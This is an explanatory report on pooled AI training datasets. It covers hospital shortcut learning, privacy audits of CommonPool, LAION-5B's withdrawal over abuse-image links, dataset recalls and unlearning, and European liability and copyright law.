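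A scanner also photographs the body in sections, which software then joins. Some joins had overlapping slices, which the researchers could correct without losing information, but others had gaps where part of the image was missing. The researchers planned to rejoin the original sections, but abandoned this halfway through after discovering that the originals were incomplete for about 20% of sessions. They instead corrected the joined images as well as they could.

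Around 30% of the available sessions came from before a major change in how one hospital set up its scans, and they looked noticeably different from the rest. The final dataset had 736 sessions from 432 people. These rates come from one disease and two hospitals, so they may not be typical, but they suggest how much contributors' practices can affect a pool even when no one is careless.

### Models that recognise the hospital

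Pooled data can also mislead a model even when nothing is wrong with any individual scan. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A model could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by identifying which hospital had taken the X-ray. A network that Zech's team trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. Such a network can use clues unrelated to the lungs, including the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an image.

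The team scored its models by how often they ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. The trained model scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University.

Zech's team then artificially varied the pneumonia rates to test whether they were responsible. When the disease was made ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher on X-rays from those two hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is fairly direct evidence that the pooling itself created the misleading clue.

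The problem was more extreme in some public COVID-19 datasets, which took their COVID scans from one source and their healthy scans from another. DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on such data relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs, and did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

Someone who inspected these scans one at a time would find nothing wrong. With source labels, a curator can use simple arithmetic to compare how common the disease is at each hospital. If the rates differ a lot, the curator can train a model to guess the hospital and measure its accuracy. The most convincing test is to train the diagnostic model without one hospital's scans and then test it on them.

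The labels may need to record more than the hospital's name. If Doran's older scans came from sicker patients on average, a model could learn to recognise the scanner's old settings instead of the disease, even within one hospital.

### Data held back for testing

Anyone can train a model on a public dataset and then test it on the same images, by accident or on purpose. For this reason, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American repository that began with COVID-19 scans, publishes about 80% of its data and withholds the other 20% for independent testing. Baughan and colleagues have described how MIDRC divides patients between the two parts so that each has a similar mix of ages, sexes, races and COVID results. All of a patient's scans go to the same part.

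Holding data back protects against memorised scans and against developers who adjust a model until it does well on a familiar test. It gives much less protection against hospital shortcuts if the reserved patients come from the same hospitals as the public ones. In Zech's experiment, a reserve of that kind would have produced the inflated score of 0.931. To find the shortcut, the repository would have to reserve every scan from at least one hospital, which developers could then not use for training. A large repository can probably spare those scans, but one with only three or four contributors would lose much of the variety in its training data.

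### What outsiders found in CommonPool

In one of the most thorough outside audits of a web corpus, Hong and colleagues examined how much personal information remained in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions, after its curators had tried to protect people's privacy. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% sample, or 12.8 million items, using the curators' program with its standard settings.

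The auditors searched the text inside the images for words such as "résumé" and "cover letter". They checked the resulting 3,634 images by hand and removed illegible documents, obvious fakes and pictures of other things, which left 805. They then looked online for the people named and confirmed 168 matches, accepting a match only if a LinkedIn profile or news article shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title, city or graduation year.

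The sample was a thousandth of the pool, so 168 documents imply about 168,000 in the whole pool. Another random sample would have given a slightly different count, so the team calculated a range of 136,000 to 200,000 and published the lower end as "at least 136,000". The real number is probably higher, because the search missed résumés without the right keywords and people without a public profile.

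Of the 168 documents, 112 gave a physical address, and at least 11 of those were home addresses. Many had a date of birth or a photograph. Some included the contact details of referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The wider audit also found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

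Hong's team also tested the blurring of faces. CommonPool's curators had used a free program called SCRFD to locate faces. The auditors ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 random images, and it detected faces in 1,445 where SCRFD had detected none. People then checked all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357 and no face in 234.

The 854 images are 0.854% of the sample, and 0.854% of 12.8 billion is about 109 million. Allowing for sampling error, Hong and colleagues estimate that between 100 million and 119 million images have missed faces. This too is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out faces that both programs missed and images in which SCRFD blurred one person but not another. However, most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels and would be hard to recognise. The estimate also covers all 12.8 billion links, although more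 than a fifth of those in the sample no longer worked.

The curators had some warning of this result, because SCRFD missed 9.5% of faces in their own tests before release. In a pool as large as CommonPool, a miss rate of that size leaves tens of millions of people exposed.

The audit could not rely on automatic tools alone, because the software used to find personal details often mistook random digits for bank or identity numbers and worked mainly in English. The team counted only items that a person had confirmed, which limited how many it could check.

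Broken links also limited what the audit could examine. Of the links that failed, 19% failed because the website refused access. In some of these cases the picture still opened in an ordinary browser, apparently because the site's owner had blocked only automatic downloads. Developers who downloaded from the same list in 2023 may still have those pictures, but an auditor who downloads from it later will not get them. The audit therefore describes CommonPool as it stood in April 2025, and earlier models may have been trained on more of its pictures.

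### Who is able to find what

| Auditor | Access needed | Best placed to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | Original files, source labels and the contributors' staff | Missing originals and misunderstood conventions | Problems that would embarrass the curator or that nobody asked about |
| User | The data, its documentation and enough computing power to train a model | Faults that spoil the user's own model | Harm to people in the data |
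| Outsider | A public copy or supervised access, and freedom to publish | Harm that neither curators nor users have measured | Where a fault came from, and what older versions contained |

Curators have the best chance of explaining a fault. Doran's team could search a hospital's archive and learn that the originals were incomplete, which nobody could have worked out from the finished dataset. Hou and colleagues, whose inspectors watched every robot recording, could also address a cause of faults by putting operators on rotating shifts, because tired people make worse recordings. But curators also decide what to measure and publish, and a team that has spent a year on a dataset has little reason to look for faults in it.

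Users have a strong reason to look for faults that hurt performance, such as bad data that causes a robot to drop objects. Because they routinely train models, they can also test for problems that appear only after training, such as a model relying on which hospital its data came from. But privacy failures rarely affect performance. CommonPool's curators found that models did about equally well with faces blurred or visible, so a developer who looked only at test scores would not notice that the blurring had failed.

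Outsiders can ask questions that nobody inside the project has an interest in asking. CommonPool is public, so Hong's team could audit it without permission and publish whatever they found. But anyone else could also gather the passports and home addresses that the team gathered. The team kept the images on a secure server and altered the details of every example they printed.

Medical pools that keep scans on their own computers are safer in this respect but harder to audit from outside. Users of the European cancer atlas EUCAIM, for example, cannot download scans to personal devices. An independent auditor would need an account, permission to run tests across hospitals, and an agreement that the hospitals cannot suppress the results. To look for hospital shortcuts, the auditor would also need to know which hospital supplied each scan, though not which patient. A code for each hospital would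 be enough to start with, and the host could reveal a hospital's name if the auditor found a serious problem there.

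## What happens when a fault is found after release?

A curator who learns of a fault in a released pool can correct the official copy, but usually has no control over any copies that other people have already downloaded, or over any datasets or models they have built from them. The best-documented example is LAION-5B, a web corpus of 5.85 billion image links.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The investigation found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

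Researchers may not lawfully search for such images, so the team relied on image fingerprints, as Thiel explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team started with links that LAION's own software had rated as probably explicit. It submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are allowed to view such material, checked the matches. The team then searched for images that resembled the confirmed ones and found hundreds of thousands more to check with PhotoDNA. Software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, searched for abuse images that were not yet on any list.

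According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset. Roughly 30% of the links it checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that the true number of abuse images was two to five times what the team had found.

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) called the removal temporary and said, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European law required the immediate deletion of the illegal data.

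LAION (2024) later complained that it had heard about the findings from the press, only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is partly fair, because with more warning LAION could have prepared instructions for users before everyone learned from the news that there was something to find. But Thiel told Hendrix that the investigation began because someone outside Stanford had noticed suspicious content and could not get anyone to act. 404 Media also found public chat messages showing that LAION's leaders knew in 2021 that abuse images might get into their datasets.

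The repair took eight months. LAION could not simply publish a corrected list, because anyone could have compared it with the old one to find the links to abuse images. LAION also had to find these links without opening them. It obtained about 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and another 3,114 from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the picture behind a link.

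The comparison matched 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. LAION removed them, along with links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. To hide the illegal links among other removals, it also removed about 65 million items that its software rated as very likely explicit and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. At most one removed item in 29,000 matches a known abuse image. LAION published the result in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, along with a stricter version that leaves out about 176 million items. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the items that were removed.

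LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of abuse links, but that limit applies only to images on the lists it used. An exact hash doesn't match a resized copy, and the lists contain only images that somebody has reported. Thiel's 3,114 hashes produced 1,714 matches, and LAION gives no reason for the difference. Removing 65 million likely explicit items probably also removed some of the abuse images that the hashes missed.

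### Links instead of images

In its legal notice, LAION denies responsibility for the content its links lead to. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of its curators replied that the website hosting them was responsible. LAION had to download pictures to check their captions, which led to a copyright case against it. But the developers who ran a download program ended up holding the full set of images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the whole dataset had abuse images, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions.

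Some faults are easier to repair when a dataset is distributed as a list of links. If a website deletes a picture, nobody who uses the list afterwards will get it, even if the curator does nothing. But people who have already downloaded it keep their copies, and if the curator only removes the link, the picture stays on the web. LAION noted with concern that about 1,000 links to known abuse images still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset.

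LAION asked users to delete or clean their old copies, but it had no list of those users and no way to check whether they complied. The company Runway did not remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model trained on part of LAION-5B, from Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A researcher had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available. Other users soon put a copy back on the same website. That November, a Thorn case study from Partnership on AI (2024) still rated the model a uniquely high risk, partly because of its training data.

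### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

LAION explained what it was doing, but other dataset makers have not always done so. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examines six well-known datasets that their makers withdrew or cut down after criticism. Three disappeared from their websites, which gave no explanation. Only the makers of Tiny Images, a collection with many offensive pictures and labels, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

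Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face photographs, in April 2019. Within two months, somebody had uploaded it to a file-sharing site. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M or two other datasets of faces and people. They found, as Luccioni and colleagues report, that researchers had used the MS-Celeb-1M data hundreds of times in papers published after its removal.

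A withdrawn dataset can also remain available inside other datasets. According to Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, at least 20 datasets have incorporated Labeled Faces in the Wild, another of the three that Peng's team studied. If its makers withdrew it, a notice on its web page would not reach people who had downloaded one of those 20.

A later search suggests that use of a faulty dataset may decline over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in earlier research. But the search used Google to look for the dataset's name, so it would have missed private projects and renamed copies.

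Corrections can fail to reach a pool even when the original publisher announces them properly. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 38,422 retracted scientific papers in peS2o, a large collection of papers for training language models, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. Journals had retracted all of these before December 2022. For 79% of the papers in a sample, the collection did not mention the retraction anywhere. Gracia also checked 2,082 official corrections to European laws and found that a legal training dataset still had the uncorrected wording in 95.5% of cases. An AI model did nearly all the reading and checking for this study, and several quality controls failed at first, so the figures are approximate.

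Labelling corrections may help. When Gracia showed five language models the original and corrected versions of a passage and asked which applied, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version had its date and a label showing which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. But the labels were in the question, and nobody has yet shown that labels in training data would work as well.

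### What a recall needs

A recall needs more than a corrected file. LAION did better on some parts of it than on others.

| Requirement | Purpose | LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Version records | Users can tell whether their copy has the fault | Users can compare old and new lists |
| List of recipients | The curator can contact everyone affected | None |
| Notice | Users learn what is wrong and what to do | Public announcements and news coverage |
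| Deletion | Faulty items disappear from existing copies | A request, with no confirmation |
| Decision about models | Developers know whether to retrain, restrict or withdraw them | No instructions in either announcement |

Version identifiers help only if users recorded which version they downloaded. The notice also has to be where users will see it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends displaying it on the page where people used to download the dataset, and cites a warning about Tiny Images on the website Papers with Code as an example. Meta closed that website in 2025, so notices need to be kept somewhere that doesn't depend on one company's continued support. Luccioni and colleagues propose a central register of withdrawn datasets, with permanent identifiers and a way to appeal against a withdrawal.

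### People who want to leave

Sometimes a person no longer wants to be in a dataset, even though the data is accurate and lawful. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sets out unusually clear terms for withdrawal. Its dataset contains 164 hours of recordings of robots working alongside people, and about ten employees appear in it. If one of them withdraws before release, the team deletes every recording of that person, including backups. If the person withdraws after release, the team removes the recordings from the copies it controls within 14 business days, leaves them out of future versions and stops using them in its own training.

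The consent form states that nobody can recall copies others have already downloaded. The team blurred all faces before release, which gives employees some protection in those copies too. The terms don't mention models the team has already trained.

A patient's chances of having a scan withdrawn from use depend on how the archive works. Deleting a scan from the European cancer atlas EUCAIM would prevent any further use of it, because users can't download scans to their own devices. But La Fe hospital in Valencia kept no link between patients and scans, so it may be unable to identify which ones to delete. If a hospital that contributed to The Cancer Imaging Archive has kept such a link, the archive can delete its own copy of the scan but can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

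Opting out of web data is harder because people first have to discover that they are in it. Hugging Face works with a tool from Spawning AI that lets people search for their personal information in CommonPool and remove it. Website owners can also post instructions to crawlers in a file called robots.txt. But Hong and colleagues note that many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only after Common Crawl had made the snapshots behind CommonPool. At the time of their audit, the program that downloads CommonPool's images ignored a site's current robots.txt file, though it obeyed tags on individual images. If the program checked the file each time, an owner's new restrictions would at least apply to all later downloads.

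### Repairing or deleting models

Correcting the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The most reliable fix is to retrain the model without the faulty data. This may be cheap for a small robot model and very expensive for a large language model. It also works only if people switch to the new version. In 2022, Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data with far fewer explicit images, but many users stayed with version 1.5.

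Removing only the faulty items may not be enough either. Image generators can combine what they learn from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Retraining Stable Diffusion without the 2,236 links would probably not remove that ability. A developer would have to exclude much more, such as all explicit images or all pictures of children.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular items without repeating the whole training. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method in 2019. A developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs by majority vote. To remove one item, the developer retrains only one model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. But if 2,236 bad items are spread at random, each part has about 112 of them and all 20 models need retraining.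 In a pool, it would make more sense to keep each contributor's data in one part, so that a fault from one hospital affects only one model. The developer would need source labels and would have to choose this split before training starts. Voting also works better for models that classify scans than for models that generate pictures.

Developers of large models mostly use approximate unlearning methods, which train the finished model further to remove the effects of the unwanted items while preserving the effects of the other data. Pawelczyk and colleagues found in 2024 that several of these methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data. In the same year, Łucki and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous knowledge that one method had apparently removed. A model that passes a test immediately after unlearning may therefore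 still contain most of what the method was meant to remove. Many of these methods also need a copy of the unwanted items, and a developer can't lawfully keep abuse images for this purpose.

Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the models it had developed from users' pictures. The company had combined those pictures with public face datasets to train face recognition. In 2022 the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app, had to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that European authorities could also order the deletion of a model if its developer had used personal data unlawfully. Such an order doesn't bind others who have already downloaded the model.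 The regulator also has to find out which data the company used, which many developers don't publish.

Deleting every model trained on any withdrawn item would often be excessive. If one patient withdrew from the data behind Pai and colleagues' CT model, destroying the model would be a large loss to its users and do little for that patient, provided the model can't reproduce the scan. The case for withdrawing a model is much stronger when it can generate abuse images, because the harm continues as long as people use it.

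### Is it worth asking who downloads the data?

In a gated release, users must identify themselves and accept terms before they can download the data. LAION released Re-LAION-5B this way and asks for each user's affiliation, so in any future recall it could contact users from a list.

A list of people who requested access to a dataset may be of limited use for telling users about a fault. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare answers from AI models and vote for the better one. The resulting preference data is available on Hugging Face, where 778 people have requested access to the datasets. When the team surveyed requesters in October 2025, only 25 replied, though people would probably take a recall notice more seriously than a survey. The French government's open data website also offers the same datasets without requiring an access request, so the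 team doesn't know who all the users are.

Restricting access can also make faults harder to find. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-5B's predecessor, argues that closing a dataset after criticism is often a step backwards, because it does little to fix the underlying problem and makes further research difficult. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was open, and suspected that companies' private datasets had similar problems that outsiders could not check.

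If users must register with a working email address to get a dataset, the curator can contact most of them when a fault is found. Automatic approval will put off few auditors, but a curator who decides case by case may refuse critics. For data about people, registration with automatic approval seems worth the small loss of openness. It is harder to justify for recordings of robot arms stacking blocks, where a public list of corrections would probably be enough.

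If a pool consists of links, corrections could also reach users whose names aren't known. The program that users need to fetch the images could check a public list of withdrawn items each time it runs. For illegal images, the list could contain hashes mixed with many harmless ones, as LAION suggests for filtering in general. However, anyone who had finished downloading and never ran the program again would still have the old data.

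## Who is liable when pooled data causes harm?

Suppose twenty hospitals each give a curator 1,000 lung scans. At one hospital, a spreadsheet error has labelled 300 scans that show tumours as clear. The curator merges the collections, a host distributes the pool, and a company trains a diagnostic model on it and sells the model to clinics. At one clinic the model misses a patient's tumour, and her treatment starts eight months late.

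The hospital made the mistake, the curator didn't catch it, the company sold the model and a doctor relied on it. The patient needs at least one of them to be liable to her. Whoever pays her will want to recover the money from the others. Legislation mostly determines whom she can claim from, while contracts have more influence on who finally bears the cost.

### What the contracts cover

A contributor can give the curator a warranty, which is a promise that something is true, with damages due if it is not. It can also give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses the curator suffers. But the promise has to cover what went wrong. The declarations that Open X-Embodiment and The Cancer Imaging Archive require are mainly about whether the contributor obtained its data lawfully. The hospital in the example collected its scans lawfully, so that promise would not help anyone. The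 curator would need a promise about the labels, for instance that two radiologists had read every scan.

Curators usually promise their users even less. CommonPool's table of links carries the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0. Hong and colleagues point out that this licence covers the table and not the pictures. The licence excludes any warranty of accuracy or ownership and, as far as the law allows, any liability for losses.

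A data use agreement is a contract that sets what recipients may do with shared data. It typically forbids them to identify patients or pass the data on, and requires them to report breaches. Nearly all of the agreement's duties fall on recipients. These duties protect the patients whose data is pooled, but they give a developer no remedy if a label is wrong.

The company in the example therefore has no contract with the hospital, and its contract with the curator contains no promises about the labels. A company that buys data can negotiate for more protection, such as an indemnity, but an indemnity is worth only as much as the party giving it can pay. A €5 million indemnity from a research group with no assets, for example, would not protect the company.

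None of these contracts binds the patient, because she signed none of them.

### Why causation is hard to prove

If the patient sues the hospital for negligence, she usually has to show that its error caused her injury. It is also doubtful that a hospital owes a duty of care to a stranger whom another clinic treats with a model the hospital has never heard of.

One way to test whether the 300 wrong labels caused the model to miss her tumour is to retrain it without them. This has to be done many times, because training involves chance and two models trained on the same data can give different results for a difficult scan. Suppose an expert trains 20 models with the wrong labels and 20 with correct ones. Her tumour is missed by 12 models in the first group and 7 in the second, so the wrong labels have raised the risk of a miss from 35% to 60%.

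A court that asks whether the error was more likely than not to have caused the miss could still reject her claim. Of every 60 misses with the wrong labels, about 35 would have happened anyway, assuming that the wrong labels never helped a model find the tumour. The error therefore accounts for the other 25, or 42%. To pass 50%, the error would have had to more than double the risk of a miss.

Pooling also makes it harder to establish who is liable. Five hospitals may each have supplied a few wrong labels that caused harm only in combination. Clarke and colleagues found, in small language models, that data can be harmless alone but harmful in a mixture. It is then unclear whether the contributor or the curator who mixed the data caused the fault. And if the curator discarded the records of which hospital supplied each scan, nobody can remove one hospital's scans to test whether they caused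 the harm.

### The developer as manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not at fault, so an injured patient does not have to prove negligence. The directive, which replaces rules from 1985, counts software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

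A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The patient must prove that the model was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove why it was defective, so she can leave the spreadsheet out of her case. The company has to address the spreadsheet later if it wants to recover its money from the hospital.

The directive also makes her case easier to prove. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the model was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The directive's preamble cites machine learning as an example of such complexity. The company can contest these presumptions.

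Courts can also treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Copies of a model are more alike than physical products from the same series, so if one patient proves in court that a version is defective, the ruling could help everyone whose tumour that version missed.

The disclosure rules cover only evidence that the defendant has, so access to records held by third parties, such as the hospital, depends on national law. A company that never received source labels cannot disclose them, and the directive does not seem to penalise it for not having them.

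Two possible defences for the developer look weak here. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. But testing a model on a hospital left out of its training is a well-known method, and it might well have revealed the pattern of missed tumours. The company would also owe the patient full compensation for a defective model even if someone else were to blame, such as a saboteur who had changed the labels on purpose.

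### Is a dataset a product?

The patient probably can't use the directive against the hospital or the curator. The directive's preamble excludes information and the content of digital files, and a table of diagnoses looks much more like information than like software. But the preamble guides courts without binding them, so until a court decides the question, the patient could still argue that training data is a component of a model. A component can be intangible, and a company that makes a defective one is liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product.

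Robot recordings come a little closer to being covered by the directive, which includes digital files that control machinery to produce a physical object, such as a design for a 3D printer. A recorded trajectory could fit that description if a factory replayed it to make something. But in a training set it is one of a million examples, and no machine follows it directly.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects, but the original makers are not. If CT-FM, Pai and colleagues' model for reading CT scans, qualifies for the exemption, a company that sells a tumour detector based on it would be liable for defects caused by the original training data.

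A public hospital that adapts CT-FM for its own patients may also be liable as if it were a software company. Under the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, and commercial activity can include a publicly funded service.

### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. One article applies the new rules to products placed "after" that date, and the old rules continue only for those placed "before" it, which leaves out the day itself. The preamble suggests that the new rules cover it.

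The new rules do not cover diagnostic models that were already on sale before the start date. People harmed by these models must rely on the 1985 rules, under which software's status as a product was disputed. However, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so retraining an old model on a new pool of data could bring it under the new rules.

Each country also has to pass its own law, because people generally can't rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A patient injured in Austria may therefore have to sue under older national law for a while.

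### Duties under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates what developers do before anyone is hurt. Article 10 requires the developer of a high-risk system to consider where its training, validation and test data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what biases or gaps it has. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

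These duties fall on the developer, even when the pool's curator did most of the work on the data. A developer that downloads 20,000 scans has to get answers from the curator or examine the data itself, and can't just rely on the curator's reputation. Both options are much easier if the pool has kept its source labels.

Article 10 does not yet apply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The second group includes robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* guidance, and the original Act also put much diagnostic software in it.

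The delay affects compensation too. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A breach of Article 10 could therefore help a patient win her case, but probably not before August 2028. Until then, she would have to rely on breaches of other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

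### Claims by people in the data

A privacy violation alone does not give rise to a claim under the Product Liability Directive, so people whose scans or photographs are in a pool have to use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead. Article 82 entitles anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation to compensation, including for distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the claimant must show actual damage as well as a breach, though the damage doesn't have to be serious.

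Claims go mainly against controllers, the parties that decide why and how to process personal data. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, parties that decide this together are joint controllers and must agree on who handles each duty, such as answering a patient's request to leave the pool. The patient can still exercise her rights against any of them.

Suppose a hospital and a curator plan a pooled dataset together and release a scan with the patient's name still visible. A court values her distress at €2,000. Each is liable for the full amount unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. She can claim all of it from the curator, who can then recover the hospital's share. Their agreement can affect how they divide the payment, but it can't reduce her compensation.

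Shared responsibility for data doesn't necessarily cover every later use of it. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a shopping website that had embedded Facebook's Like button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, a hospital could share responsibility for releasing scans to a pool without being responsible for every model that strangers train on them.

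Curators of web corpora have tended to refer complaints to the hosting website, as LAION's did over the leaked medical records. The website may well have broken the law, but a curator that chooses what to collect and downloads it probably has its own liability, because it has made its own decisions about the data. Hong and colleagues quote the CommonPool curators' statement that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". That warning is useful to developers, but it would make it hard for the curators to claim they did not know.

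A host usually has more protection, since European law generally shields companies that store other people's material until they learn it is illegal. That protection is narrower for personal data than it once seemed. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the operator of a classified-advertising website was a controller of the personal data in users' advertisements. It is unclear how far this ruling applies to companies that host datasets.

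Few people whose data is in web corpora are likely to claim compensation. Most don't know their data is there, and a payment for mild distress would rarely cover a lawyer's fee. Regulators can fine a controller or order it to delete a model without waiting for a claim.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The best-known lawsuit against the curator of a pooled dataset is about copyright. In 2021 LAION downloaded a preview of a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website, to check whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms forbade automated programs. Kneschke argues that the download infringed his copyright, and wants an injunction to stop LAION from copying his picture. The case concerns this copy, not the link that LAION later published, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which reproduces the court's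 press release.

German copyright law has two relevant exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing works by computer to obtain information. Section 44b covers anyone, but copyright holders can opt out. For works online, they must do so in machine-readable form. Section 60d covers only non-commercial research organisations and has no opt-out.

Kneschke lost in Hamburg's Regional Court in September 2024 and again in its Higher Regional Court in December 2025. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge compares the judgments.

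| Question | Regional Court, 2024 | Higher Regional Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research exception cover LAION's copy? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the general exception cover it? | Left open | Yes |
| Is an opt-out in ordinary language machine-readable? | Generally, yes | Not shown for 2021 |

The later court reasoned that the law is meant to let automated processes run without human intervention. An opt-out therefore has to be one that a program can interpret, and Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret the agency's wording in 2021. The answer might be different for a picture copied in 2026, when language models can easily interpret website terms.

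Both courts accepted that building the dataset was research, even though companies could use the result. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the higher court based this view on LAION's decision to give its data to everyone. Critics of this reading have a point, because it lets a non-profit organisation copy pictures whose owners have objected and publish a list that commercial developers then use.

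But the developers cannot rely on the curator's research exception. A company that downloads the pictures makes its own copies, and in Germany it needs the general exception, which lets rightsholders opt out. Whether that exception also covers training is disputed. Technology's Legal Edge reads the 2025 judgment as leaving the question open, while Hogan Lovells reads it as favouring training. In a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised, a Munich court, LG München I (2025), held that the exception covers copying to build a training dataset but not the copying that occurs in training the model. It also held the models' operator liable for infringing answers. On that view, the curator runs little risk of liability compared with the developer.

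Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. Its decision is due on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the news site Zeitgeistish. That decision may not end the case. After the hearing, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Such a referral usually adds more than a year.

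In another case, already before the Court of Justice, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot that drew on its news articles. An Advocate General, who gives the court an independent, non-binding opinion, considered the case in November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. Szpunar discusses training anyway, but warns that some of the opinion's views are provisional. The opinion accepts that training involves copying protected works, but would leave training mostly permitted, according to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026).

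The two cases suggest an awkward incentive, because a curator who is open about what a pool contains is easier to sue. LAION published its list, so a photographer could look for a picture in it and sue. Google has not published a comparable list for Gemini, and the publisher's complaint about training rests on an assumption.

### Do disclosure laws help?

Laws that require every developer to describe its training data could weaken that incentive. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and fines became possible a year later. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect this duty. A model that only reads lung scans would usually fall outside Article 53 because it isn't general-purpose.

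California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to provide a high-level summary of their training data. The summary has twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or synthetic material. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

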